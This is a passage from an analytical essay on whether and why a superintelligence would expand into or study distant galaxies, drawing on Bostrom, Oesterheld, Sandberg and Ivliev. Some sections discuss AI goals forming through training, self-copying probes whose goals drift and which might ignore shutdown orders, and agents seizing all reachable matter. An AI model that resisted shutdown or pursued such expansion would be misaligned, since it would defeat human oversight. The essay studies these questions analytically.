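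This argument is convincing for an agent that starts without curiosity. The further claim that an agent with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation is less convincing. An agent whose drive is only a habit has good reason to improve it, but one that has come to want discoveries for their own sake would object to losing that want, because it would then make fewer discoveries, just as the cube-maker objects to the pill. Whether a machine would keep its curiosity therefore depends on whether training gives it the habit or the goal.

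Yudkowsky and Soares accept that curiosity could become an end in itself. They say that large language models might get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for novelty because exploring helped them survive, and people now study galaxies that have no effect on their survival. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* suggests how this could happen in a machine. Training favors motivations that produce behavior that gets those motivations selected. Where exploring is rewarded, a system that values discovery for its own sake could behave the same way as one that calculates its usefulness, so training would not favor either. Training would tend to remove a love of discovery that wasted time on useless puzzles. But an interest in distant galaxies would probably waste no time in training, because a system learning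 to write software has no opportunity to visit them.

Another commenter on Soares's post doubts that useful exploration has to produce a curious machine. Animals need curiosity because each one starts life knowing little and has to learn before it dies. Robots could pool their experience and copy what they had learned into every new body. A fleet could even explore without any curious members if each robot kept acting on one theory until it succeeded or failed, and the others learned from the result. Developers can also train systems on records of what humans have already learned. These alternatives weaken the claim that every powerful mind must be curious, though they don't show that developers will choose them.

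A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that systems that directly value greater intelligence, more options and a larger model of the world would tend to outcompete systems that value paperclips. A paperclip maker would have to translate its goal into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changed, which its rivals would not. The essay cites humans as evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable, since an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the afterglow of the Big Bang. Even an agent that had beaten all its rivals would need to keep learning to watch for new threats and control its own descendants.

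Translation seems to take too little effort to support this argument. The cube-maker would need to work out what counts as titanium only occasionally, and its whole galaxy could share the answer. It could also devote as many resources to intelligence as any rival for as long as this helped it to win. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would gain no advantage by devoting more beyond that point. The essay concedes that curiosity can appear in an agent's behavior without being a final goal, but replies that final goals might be more stable when the agent changes its mind about the world. That is possible, but the essay gives no experiment or model that shows it.

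Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that an agent would want to become more intelligent, which is different from wanting to know what other galaxies contain. Such an agent would want those galaxies' matter to build computers. It would care about a planet's history only if knowing it could improve the agent's thinking.

The recent experiments with noisy televisions are only weak evidence in this dispute. In the four-room maze, an agent explored without any separate reward for novelty, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a mind can explore without being driven by curiosity. But the agent was a small system in a small maze, and its designers chose what it learned from. The experiment can't show whether a system that understood its own training would treat exploration as a means or as an end, or whether it would keep a taste for novelty once it could change itself.

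Curiosity could affect distant regions even if it were only one of an agent's many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that has 200 goals. If curiosity were one of them, and all 200 had equal weight and quickly diminishing returns, the machine might devote about one two-hundredth of its resources to curiosity, or 100 million of 20 billion reachable galaxies. It could also study the other galaxies before using them for something else, which would interfere far less with its other goals than leaving those galaxies untouched.

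## Caring about who lives far away

Curiosity would give a superintelligence a reason to study the inhabitants of another galaxy, but no reason to care whether they were happy. It might still care, either because its designers wanted it to or because it picked up the concern from human writing. How it would treat distant regions would then depend on whose welfare it counts.

### People who could exist

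Some utilitarians want the total amount of welfare to be as large as possible, and they count each additional happy person as a gain. For an agent with this goal, an empty galaxy is a wasted opportunity. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that it has about 10^13 stars, that a planet-sized computer could use one star's power to perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then support

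10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For biological people, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

The computing figures come from speculative designs, and nobody knows whether a simulated person would be conscious. These doubts matter little to the argument, because even if the biological estimate were a million times too high, each second of delay would still lose ten million lives.

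Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor expanding as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe that prevents expansion loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures support this, since an agent would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies. An agent that wanted to maximize welfare could therefore spend a very long time testing its probes.

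Bostrom points out that the argument does not depend on utilitarianism. It works for anyone who adds up the value of separate lives and does not discount the future, whether that value lies in pleasure, friendship or noble character. He thinks it would survive some discounting too, but the rate would have to be tiny. For 10^13 stars 50 million light years away, the limit (ln N)/t is about 0.00006% a year, so an agent as impatient as the discounter would care about future people only around nearby stars.

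This agent resembles the cube-maker, with happy people in place of cubes, and would have no more interest in an empty galaxy's detailed structure.

### People who already exist

Other utilitarians care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this person-affecting view, leaving a galaxy empty is no loss to the people who might have lived there, but its resources still matter if people alive today could live long enough to use them. Bostrom suggests that advanced technology might let them live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, in which case they could benefit from far more resources than anyone can today.

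Speed matters much more on this view, because people die during any delay. About 60 million people die each year, and a one-percentage-point chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among today's eight billion people. If advanced technology could stop people dying, and each death counted equally, reducing the risk by one point would be worth a delay of about 16 months, compared with more than 10 million years on the total view.

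The guardian cares about the present and future inhabitants of its planet, but it would not care about a trillion happy people in Andromeda unless they affected the planet. Its designers would also have to decide whether it should protect the planet or its people. If some inhabitants moved to another star, a guardian of the planet would stop caring about them, while a guardian of the people would take an interest in every region they settled.

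### Beings who are already there

An agent that wanted to relieve suffering on other worlds, or to protect their inhabitants, would need to know the detailed structure of those worlds. It would act differently toward two galaxies with identical resources if only one had a planet full of suffering animals, whereas in the toy universe of bits, a distant string provided the same energy whether it was 0110 or 1001. The agent would have to find out which planet the animals were on, what their lives were like, and what would improve them.

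Even a small chance of inhabitants could change the agent's plans. In the earlier survey example, a launch used 1 unit of utility and gained 100 if the region was empty. With a 0.1% chance of inhabitants, the cube-maker launched without looking, because a conflict would lose it only 500. If an agent cared about the inhabitants and would lose a million by destroying them, launching without looking would have an expected utility of about −901, so the agent would stay home unless it could survey the region first. A perfect survey would raise its expected utility to almost 99. A probe that could inspect a planet before mining it would do almost as well, but the agent would have to trust it to recognize unfamiliar forms of life.

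Distance makes helping difficult. By the time a probe reached Andromeda, any animal whose suffering the agent had somehow detected from home would be long dead, and its species might be extinct. The agent could help only with lasting problems, such as parasites that afflict one generation after another. The probe would also need to decide for itself whom to help and how.

### Watching without interfering

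An agent might decide that the best thing it could do for another civilization was to leave it alone. In 1973, the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that we have not seen aliens because they are deliberately leaving us alone. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes respect for autonomy as a possible motive for such restraint. Parents who hope their child will take over the family farm might still refuse to use a serum that guaranteed it, because they want the choice to be the child's own. An agent with this attitude could observe a planet closely without wanting to occupy it.

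Respect for autonomy does not explain everything the keepers of such a zoo would have to tolerate. A child who dies of malaria has no chance to become autonomous, and wild animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people to respect. Keepers who cared mainly about welfare would probably have intervened. The zoo hypothesis fits better with keepers who value independence or natural history far more than relieving suffering, or who are only curious.

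An agent that wanted to preserve a distant planet would also need to stop others from interfering. An undefended planet would last only until another agent arrived that wanted its matter for something else, such as making cubes. Leaving one planet untouched might therefore require an agent to occupy the stars around it, although it could do so quietly and use very little of their resources.

### Spreading suffering

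Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost through delay assumes these lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, partly because any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not want to. The cube-maker might run vast numbers of simulated minds as mining supervisors and not care whether they suffered. Settlers who loved nature might fill planets with wildlife, much of which would starve or be eaten. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines an agent that cares mainly about art and interesting experiences, and whose world contains wars, loneliness and blood sports.

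The more heavily one weighs suffering, the less of it is needed to make expansion bad overall. If a miserable life counts *k* times as much as a happy one, the total is negative once more than 1/(k + 1) of all lives are miserable. This threshold is half of all lives if the two count equally, about 9% if misery counts ten times as much, and about 1% if it counts a hundred times as much.

The objection seems strong enough to require changing Bostrom's conclusion. He defines safety as the probability that colonization will eventually occur, which leaves out how well it goes. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers typically use his phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion rather than through delay. An agent that gave great weight to suffering might prefer most galaxies to stay empty. It might still send probes to them, because holding a galaxy could be the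 only way to stop someone else from filling it with miserable lives.

### Agents beyond reach

No probe could help or harm anyone outside the affectable universe. Oesterheld nevertheless argues that an agent can have a reason to find out what those who live there value, and to act partly on their values. The universe is so large, and perhaps infinite, that it probably contains many agents that make decisions in similar ways. If two agents reason alike, what one chooses is evidence of what the other will choose.

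Suppose the cube-maker shares the universe with a sphere-maker, which wants as many copper spheres as possible and lives forever out of reach. Each agent cares about its favorite objects wherever they are and whoever makes them. Each has both metals but uses only one. By giving up 1 unit of cubes, the cube-maker could turn its spare copper into 100 units of spheres, and the sphere-maker could likewise give up 1 unit of spheres to make 100 units of cubes. The cube-maker's payoffs, in units of cubes, are:

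| Cube-maker's choice | Sphere-maker helps | Sphere-maker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse | 101 | 1 |

The sphere-maker's payoffs mirror these. If both help, each gets 100, and if both refuse, each gets 1.

Oesterheld assumes that an agent should take account of everything its choice reveals, including how similar agents are likely to choose. Let *p* be the probability that the sphere-maker helps if the cube-maker helps, and *q* the probability that it helps if the cube-maker refuses. The expected value is then 100p for helping and 100q + 1 for refusing. The cube-maker should help if p − q is more than 0.01, so even a weak correlation would be enough.

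A causal decision theorist judges an act only by what it would bring about. The cube-maker's choice has no effect on the sphere-maker, so *p* and *q* should be the same number when the cube-maker compares its options. Whatever the sphere-maker does, the cube-maker gets one more unit by refusing. On this view, helping is only a sign that the sphere-maker helps too, which is no reason to give up a unit. Oesterheld cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person's choice reveals what a predictor has already put in a box. About 30% of professional philosophers favored the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one.

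The case against the causal view is most persuasive when the other agent is an exact copy. Two identical deterministic programs in identical situations must give the same answer, so either both get 100 or both get 1. Oesterheld adds that a causal decision theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating with the copies, because the commitment would cause them to cooperate. But this reasoning does not extend to the sphere-maker, because it is not a copy of the cube-maker.

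An agent unsure whether the evidential or the causal view is right might still cooperate. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* reports an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that far more is at stake if the evidential view is correct, because the agent's choice is then linked to those of many others. If the cube-maker and sphere-maker are certain to choose alike, helping gains 99 units on the evidential view and loses 1 on the causal view, so the cube-maker would need just over 1% confidence in the evidential view to favor helping.

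### Learning what distant agents want

To help, the cube-maker would need to know that some distant agent wants copper spheres. No light from that agent will ever reach the cube-maker, so the cube-maker would have to use indirect evidence. Oesterheld proposes studying how evolution and culture shape values. A superintelligence could also simulate other civilizations, or observe visible inhabited planets as a sample of those too far away to see. It therefore has a reason to study a reachable civilization even if it doesn't care about that civilization's welfare.

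Some information would be harmful, however. Oesterheld imagines a game in which 20 similar people decide separately whether to cooperate. A postal worker who predicts choices almost perfectly tells each of them that nearly everyone else will refuse. Each player's choice then reveals little about the others, so each has a reason to refuse, and the prediction comes true. Without the postal worker, they might all have cooperated. Good's theorem does not apply here because the players' acts are evidence about what they are uncertain about. A superintelligence that accepted Oesterheld's argument would want to know what distant agents value, but might avoid learning what they have decided, or commit to cooperating before it found out.

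The argument also applies only to some goals. The guardian has nothing to gain, because no agent beyond the horizon can help its planet. Oesterheld makes the same point with the Namuhs, imaginary aliens who care only about their own species and cannot exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here can help them. The discounter could gain, even though it would never travel to Andromeda, because a distant agent could make cubes for it today.

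The cube-maker might gain very little in practice, because a distant agent would have to guess that someone wants titanium cubes, and few agents would consider so strange a goal. An agent that wanted happy lives or scientific knowledge could expect to gain more, since evolution may often produce creatures that want similar things.

A nearly correct guess might not be good enough either. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one small part of human values could make an outcome worthless. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile. If the values of different species vary continuously, a helper that misses one species' values will probably satisfy another's. If they form small, widely separated clusters, a near miss might satisfy nobody. We have no evidence yet to decide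 between these possibilities, because we have examined the values of only one technological species.

Oesterheld replies to the general objection about ignorance that an agent doesn't know how common its own values are either. Humans already disagree widely about what matters, so nobody should assume that their own values prevail elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat one's own values as especially important in a compromise, but an agent can't learn from it which other values to promote.

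Even if the agents knew one another's values, they would have to settle on the same compromise without talking. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains. For two agents, that product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where *u* is what an agent gets from the deal and *d* is what it would get without one. Treutlein finds that some groups could do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves. The right value of *d* is also unclear, because agents may disagree about what each would have done by default.

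DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises what may be the most serious problem. Agents' choices may be much more strongly correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. Suppose a huge universe has equally many cube-makers and sphere-makers. If one cube-maker helps the other side, this raises the chance that each other cube-maker helps by *r* and the chance that each sphere-maker helps by *s*. Each additional cube-maker that helps reduces the number of cubes by one unit, and each additional sphere-maker that helps increases it by 100. With enough agents, helping increases the expected number of cubes only if *s* is more than a hundredth of *r*. If each helper could produce only 2 units for the other side, *s* would have to be more than half of *r*.

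Nobody knows how to measure *r* and *s*. Oesterheld expects agents with different goals to share a decision theory, for the same reason that Bostrom expects intelligence to be compatible with almost any goal. But agents that share a decision theory may still choose differently. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter, who named this kind of reasoning superrationality, invited 20 friends and colleagues to play a similar game. Fourteen refused to cooperate, and some of the six who cooperated did so for reasons unrelated to superrationality. DiGiovanni doubts that the argument should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either.

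### Heeding more powerful agents

The sphere-maker was the cube-maker's equal, but some distant agents may be much more powerful than a newly built superintelligence. In his 2024 paper, Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could.

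The host might care what happens in places it cannot reach, and might influence them indirectly. For example, a powerful agent beyond the horizon could adopt a policy of making cubes only if it predicts that the cube-maker will spare inhabited planets. If the cube-maker realized this, it would have a reason to spare them. Bostrom suggests that many powerful agents might arrive at common norms by predicting one another's choices. They might also develop similar values as they matured.

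Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for following such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to reward or punish an agent, now or later. The moral reasons include ordinary courtesy. For example, a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment should perhaps leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Another moral reason is that the host may understand morality better than we do. Bostrom accepts that moral reasons might not influence a superintelligence that has no moral motives, so the cube-maker would respond only to the prudential reason.

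The guardian had nothing to gain from the sphere-maker, but it might have to take the host seriously. If its planet is part of a simulation, the operators could switch the simulation off. If the planet is real, members of the host might one day arrive in person.

Bostrom expects a good "cosmic citizen" to be cooperative and modest, and to use only part of the resources within its reach for its own purposes. He suggests that the host might prefer newcomers who could achieve their goals with limited resources. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, whereas the cube-maker would value the two equally. A superintelligence that followed such norms might settle much less of the universe than it could.

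But nobody knows what the host wants, if it exists. We can imagine a host that wants empty galaxies left alone, and just as easily one that wants them full of life. An agent that considered the two equally likely and equally powerful would have no reason to change its plans for either. The host's members might also be in conflict and share no norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds come to think alike. The assumption about expansion is especially problematic here, because whether powerful agents want to expand is part of the question.

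Bostrom acknowledges that humans know little about such norms, and expects a superintelligence to be better at working them out. Greater intelligence would help with the theory but could not supply observations from beyond the horizon. He also suggests keeping resources available until one knows more. This would sacrifice little at first, because galaxies pass out of reach slowly. But unless the host had members within reach, no message would ever come, and the agent would eventually have to decide that its theory was good enough to act on.

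## Reasons to stay home

A superintelligence with a modest goal or a high discount rate may have little use for other galaxies, and a curious one may run out of things to learn from them. Other arguments for staying home could apply even to a patient agent that wanted as much as it could get. Most of these come from writers trying to explain why we see no sign of older civilizations.

### Computing in a small space

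The futurist John Smart argues that advanced civilizations turn inward. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he compares the universe to a growing organism, in which most events are unpredictable but a few processes always have the same outcome, just as identical twins grow up to look alike. He thinks the development of civilizations is one of these processes. According to Messerly's *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"* (2016), Smart expects civilizations to move into "inner space", computing at ever smaller and denser scales until they reach something like a black hole. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart allows that young civilizations might send brief broadcasts or do some subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. He considers those that stay in ordinary space "developmental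 failures" and expects them to be very rare.

The comparison with twins is weak. Twins grow up alike because they share a genome, whereas civilizations on different planets would share only the laws of physics. Those laws determine which computers are fastest, but not what an agent will want to do with them. The cube-maker would build dense computers to plan its mining, but it would still mine. Even an agent that wanted only computation would need energy to run its dense computers, and most of the energy within reach is around other stars.

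Signal delay is a reason for a mind to stay compact. Nerve signals take roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain. Light travels 3,000 km in that time, so a machine almost as wide as the Moon could exchange signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. If the machine stretched from the Sun to Proxima Centauri, each crossing would take more than four years, and a thought that takes a person one second would take about 420 years. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could be no wider than about 3 metres.

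In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) consider a civilization as wide as a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. They point out that the effect of this delay depends on the civilization's goal. If the goal is for many local minds to be happy, each part can run at full speed without waiting for the others. If every part has to be up to date before the next step can begin, the whole civilization has to run very slowly. Even so, it would have time for about 10^25 such steps if matter lasted 10^34 years, and a mind that slowed down as a whole would not notice the wait.

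A single mind could therefore span light years if it thought slowly enough. An agent with faster rivals nearby would be at a disadvantage if it thought that slowly, so it would probably keep its own mind compact and send separate machines elsewhere. The cube-maker would lose little by this, because a factory in Andromeda could make cubes without instructions from home. Goals that require contact are harder to pursue at a distance. Sandberg and colleagues note that if knowledge had value only when the whole civilization shared it, there would be much less point in expanding far beyond one supercluster, because the expansion of space would eventually cut parts of the civilization off from each other.

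### Waiting for a colder universe

The main proposal of Sandberg and colleagues is that advanced civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool down. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It relies on a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, meaning that it resets a memory cell without keeping any record of what the cell held, it must release at least

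E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid this cost in most of its operations by performing them in a way that it could reverse. But it still has to erase some bits to correct errors and to free up memory.

The microwave background is now at about 2.7 K, a temperature at which one joule is enough to erase about 4 × 10^22 bits. The background cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10^−30 K. The surroundings will get no colder than that, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation at that temperature. One joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

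The full 10^30-fold gain would be very hard to use, because at the lowest temperatures a computer gets rid of heat so slowly that it might have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^−8 K a more realistic working temperature, and the cosmic background will reach it in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's formula, the gain would then be a factor of about 270 million. Converting the Earth entirely to energy at that temperature would still allow as many erasures as converting 800 Suns today.

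The benefit of waiting is a reason to delay using resources but a poor reason to stay home. Waiting multiplies the value of every joule, including those from other galaxies, so an agent that wanted as much computation as possible would collect more matter before going dormant. It could not collect the matter later, because everything outside our Local Group will have moved out of reach long before the 270 billion years are over. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that civilizations expand first and then wait. They calculate that a civilization could haul matter home from other clusters and gather about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, though doing so would use up more than nine-tenths of the reachable mass. If it could not power the move with diffuse gas and dark matter, it would gather only about a hundredth as much.

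A sleeping civilization would also have to guard its matter. Sandberg and colleagues suggest it would leave machines running to keep out invaders and to stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes. They think defenders might have the advantage, because moving weapons between stars takes far more resources than storing them at home. A civilization that slept without claiming anything beyond its own star would be relying on nobody else wanting it.

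The guards would have to last a very long time, but there might not need to be many of them. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system can have a positive chance of surviving forever if it slowly adds backup copies. Suppose each guard has a one in ten chance of failing in any century, the guards fail independently, and the survivors replace any that are lost. If there are 2 log₁₀ *t* guards in century *t*, the chance that all of them fail in that century is 1/*t*². This requires 4 guards in the hundredth century and only 14 after a billion years. From the hundredth century onward, the chance of ever losing them all is about 1%. The calculation would not hold if the guards shared a design flaw, because they would no longer fail independently.

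### Why waiting may gain nothing

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that civilizations have no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy has to go into the background radiation, in which case a colder background helps. But any matter below its maximum entropy can take it instead, and the universe is full of such matter.

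For example, an engine that runs on heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one could power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold object. This could continue until the two objects reached the same temperature. The number of bits they could erase is

N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is their combined entropy at the start and S_max is their combined entropy at the end. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula, so an agent could erase as many bits today as in a trillion years.

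According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting can help only after an agent has taken control of all the matter within reach and run it down to a single temperature. The agent then has nothing left to exploit except the difference in temperature between its matter and the sky. If its matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the sky has temperature T, it can erase at most

N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

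bits. When the matter is ten times as hot as the sky, the expression in brackets equals 6.7. If the agent waits until the sky is ten times colder still, it equals 94.4. An agent that acted immediately and then exploited each tiny drop in the sky's temperature would get the first 6.7 and almost nothing more.

Even at that stage, the agent could avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in an insulated container and putting entropy into it. Building containers would take matter, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives an agent another reason to take control of matter, including matter with no other use. They add that the same reasoning applies to activities other than computing. An agent that moves matter loses energy to friction, so the cube-maker would face the same choice about when to act.

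The rebuttal seems right for the present universe, where stars are hotter than the rocks around them, but it is less certain for the far future. Bennett and colleagues follow Sandberg and colleagues in treating the background as an infinite cold reservoir, and warn that this assumption may be wrong, which could undermine both arguments.

Matter that nobody controls gradually loses usable energy. Sandberg and colleagues think the loss from starlight is small, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass during its lifetime. That loss would matter little to an agent that can convert any kind of matter into energy. But an agent that could get energy only from fusion would have a strong reason to reach stars early, before they burned the fuel it needed.

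### Copies that become rivals

An agent that expands has to rely on distant machines it cannot supervise. A machine whose goal changed might use a galaxy for something else or come back as an enemy. Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a similar warning in 1983, as Ivliev (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. They feared that probes that copied themselves without limit might spread from star to star like a disease, and thought that an advanced society might refuse to build any.

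Rare copying errors could add up. Suppose every probe builds two successors, and each successor has a one in a million chance of getting an altered goal. Of the 137 billion probes in the thirty-seventh generation, about 5 million would have an altered goal.

Error-checking could prevent almost all failures caused by errors in copying a probe's goal. Sandberg and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can preserve data as accurately as anyone wants, and a probe could store its goal as data. It could also check each new copy of the goal against a 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the original. A random error would have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of going unnoticed. The probes would want to make these checks to protect their present goal.

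But a goal can also change without any damage to the data. Suppose a probe's task is to protect a planet's inhabitants, and it encounters descendants who have merged with machines. It might decide that they no longer count as inhabitants, even though its stored goal still matches the original exactly. If all the probes reasoned alike, they could make the same mistake and approve of each other's reasoning. Probes that skipped the checks might also outcompete the others by copying themselves faster and reaching new stars first. Error-checking works well against random copying errors, but nobody has shown that it could keep a goal's meaning stable for millions of years.

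With some goals, even a perfect copy would be a rival. The cube-maker and its copy can cooperate because both want cubes no matter who makes them. But if an agent wants to know as much as possible *itself*, its copy would want the same for itself, and the two might compete for the same matter to build telescopes. Such an agent would do better to send instruments than copies.

A rival is also less dangerous if it can never return, and nothing sent to the furthest nine-tenths of reachable galaxies could come back. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization that wanted guaranteed separation from competitors would welcome the growing distances between galaxy clusters. The most distant galaxies may therefore be the safest to settle for a superintelligence that wants to make cubes. A superintelligence that guards one planet would gain nothing from them, because nothing they produced could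 reach that planet.

Ivliev replies to Sagan and Newman that a civilization could keep replication slow and controlled, with local audits and the power to shut down any probe. In his example, each successful probe builds only two or three more. He calls this bounded growth, but even two successors per probe is exponential. A population of ten thousand probes would pass a billion after 17 doublings. To limit the total, the civilization would have to cap the number of generations and protect that cap from copying errors as carefully as it protects the probes' goal. A shutdown order would also take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away, and a probe whose goal had changed might ignore it.

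### Popov, Ivliev and the rational AI

In an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* on 5 May 2026, Sergei Popov gave another reason to expect little expansion. According to Ivliev's summary, Popov expects civilizations to become too complex for their members to steer, so they will increasingly delegate strategic decisions to AI. The AI would decide more rationally, and it would drop the idea of settling the Galaxy if the main motives had been prestige and romance. Ivliev also cites a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who suggested that the technologies needed to expand into space could change people's motives for expanding, and that humans might end up as passengers in systems they had created.

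Popov's argument works only if wanting prestige or romance is a mistake that better reasoning would correct. If people want a crewed starship because they think it will make them safer, an AI might show them that they are wrong. But if they want the voyage for its own sake, being rational gives an AI that serves them no reason to refuse. Ivliev makes the general point that what is rational depends on one's goals.

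He agrees with Popov that an AI might cancel heroic crewed missions, but he thinks it would still approve small probes. These could carry archives and genetic records, observe living planets up close, and provide a backup if disaster struck at home. He likewise replies to Smart that a civilization could do nearly all its computing in one place and still devote a few resources to backups, which it would need because one disaster could destroy that place.

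Ivliev's argument applies to civilizations with "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning machines that can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little biological help, and can launch probes to nearby stars. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. Since expansion after crossing it takes so few resources and is so useful, he thinks it unlikely that every civilization would refuse to expand. He infers that probably no old, stable civilization has crossed the threshold in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached us.

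Ivliev's figures suggest that the probes would need very little energy. A 10 kg probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels near the Earth's orbit would collect in about nine hours. He imagines sending one probe to each of about 10,000 stars within 100 light years, at a rate of one a year. The whole programme would take 4.5 × 10^17 joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in ten hours.

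Low speed also makes stopping much easier. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket would need tonnes of fuel to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light. At the efficiency they assume, stopping 10 kg from 1% of light speed would in principle take only about 3 kg of fuel. But the journey would take about 420 years to Proxima Centauri and 10,000 years to a star 100 light years away. Supplying the energy would therefore be easier than building a 10 kg machine that still worked on arrival and could then repair itself or make anything useful, although 10,000 years would be much easier to survive than the billions of years that some intergalactic probes would face.

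### When a backup is worth the risk

Ivliev expresses the case for backups as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy or reset a civilization confined to one place, V is the value the civilization assigns to its survival and heritage, and c is the fraction of its energy budget that the backup programme uses. He concludes that, because c is so small, a nonzero p and a finite V are enough for a risk-averse civilization to favor at least some backups.

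This conclusion does not follow. If p is one in a trillion and the programme uses resources worth a billionth of V, c is a thousand times greater than pV. The comparison also requires V and c to have the same unit, but a fraction of an energy budget is not an amount of value.

Two other quantities are missing. A backup is worth having only to the extent that it lowers the risk, so one that perished in the same disaster, or arrived too late to help, would be worth nothing. And copies that might turn hostile create a new risk. A better condition is

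(pr − q)V > C

where p is the chance of losing what the agent values at home over the whole period it is planning for, r is the share of that risk the backup removes, and q is the chance that the backup itself causes the loss. V is the value at stake, and C is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources, both in units of the agent's own utility. If q is greater than pr, the backup is a bad idea even if it costs nothing, and the more the agent values its survival, the worse the idea becomes.

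Suppose the guardian has used its solar system to lower the chance of losing its planet's inhabitants to one in a million. A machine orbiting another star cannot shield the planet from an explosion or a plague. It can help only if the disaster leaves something to save, for example if the guardian's hardware fails while the inhabitants survive. News of the failure would take four years to reach Proxima Centauri, and a replacement travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take another 420 years to arrive. If this would save the inhabitants in 5% of the cases where they would otherwise be lost, then pr is 5 × 10^−8.

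C and V can be compared if the value the guardian can protect is proportional to the energy it has. The Sun will give off about 6 × 10^43 joules over the next 5 billion years, and even launching Ivliev's 10,000 probes would take less than one part in 10^26 of that energy. C therefore hardly affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on q. The guardian should stay home if the chance that a copy will go wrong and destroy what the guardian protects is one in 10 million, but send the backup if the chance is one in 100 million. To establish the lower figure by testing alone, it would need about 300 million trials without a failure. It would also want to send very few probes, since each extra one would increase q and probably change r very little.

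The guardian could get similar protection from spare hardware in the outer solar system, which it could inspect regularly and which could take over within hours. If these spares cut the chance of disaster to one in 10 million, a backup at Proxima with the same r would save the inhabitants with a probability of only one in 200 million. That is less than the one in 100 million risk from even the safer copy, so the guardian would again stay home. It could instead send an archive that could not act or copy itself. That would make q very small, but r would be very small too, because the archive could not come back to help.

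Ivliev's case is much stronger for an agent that wants its knowledge to survive, no matter who is left to read it. An archive around another star would preserve what that agent values, so r could be close to 1 for any disaster confined to the home system. The archive would not need to build anything or make decisions, so it could hardly become a rival.

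## How motives shape the spread of intelligence, and what searches have found

If some superintelligences stay home and others leave, those that leave will determine what distant regions look like. Their motives may not last, though. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that if a wave of settlement continues long enough, the settlers who spread fastest come to lead it, whatever the founders wanted.

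### Selection at the frontier

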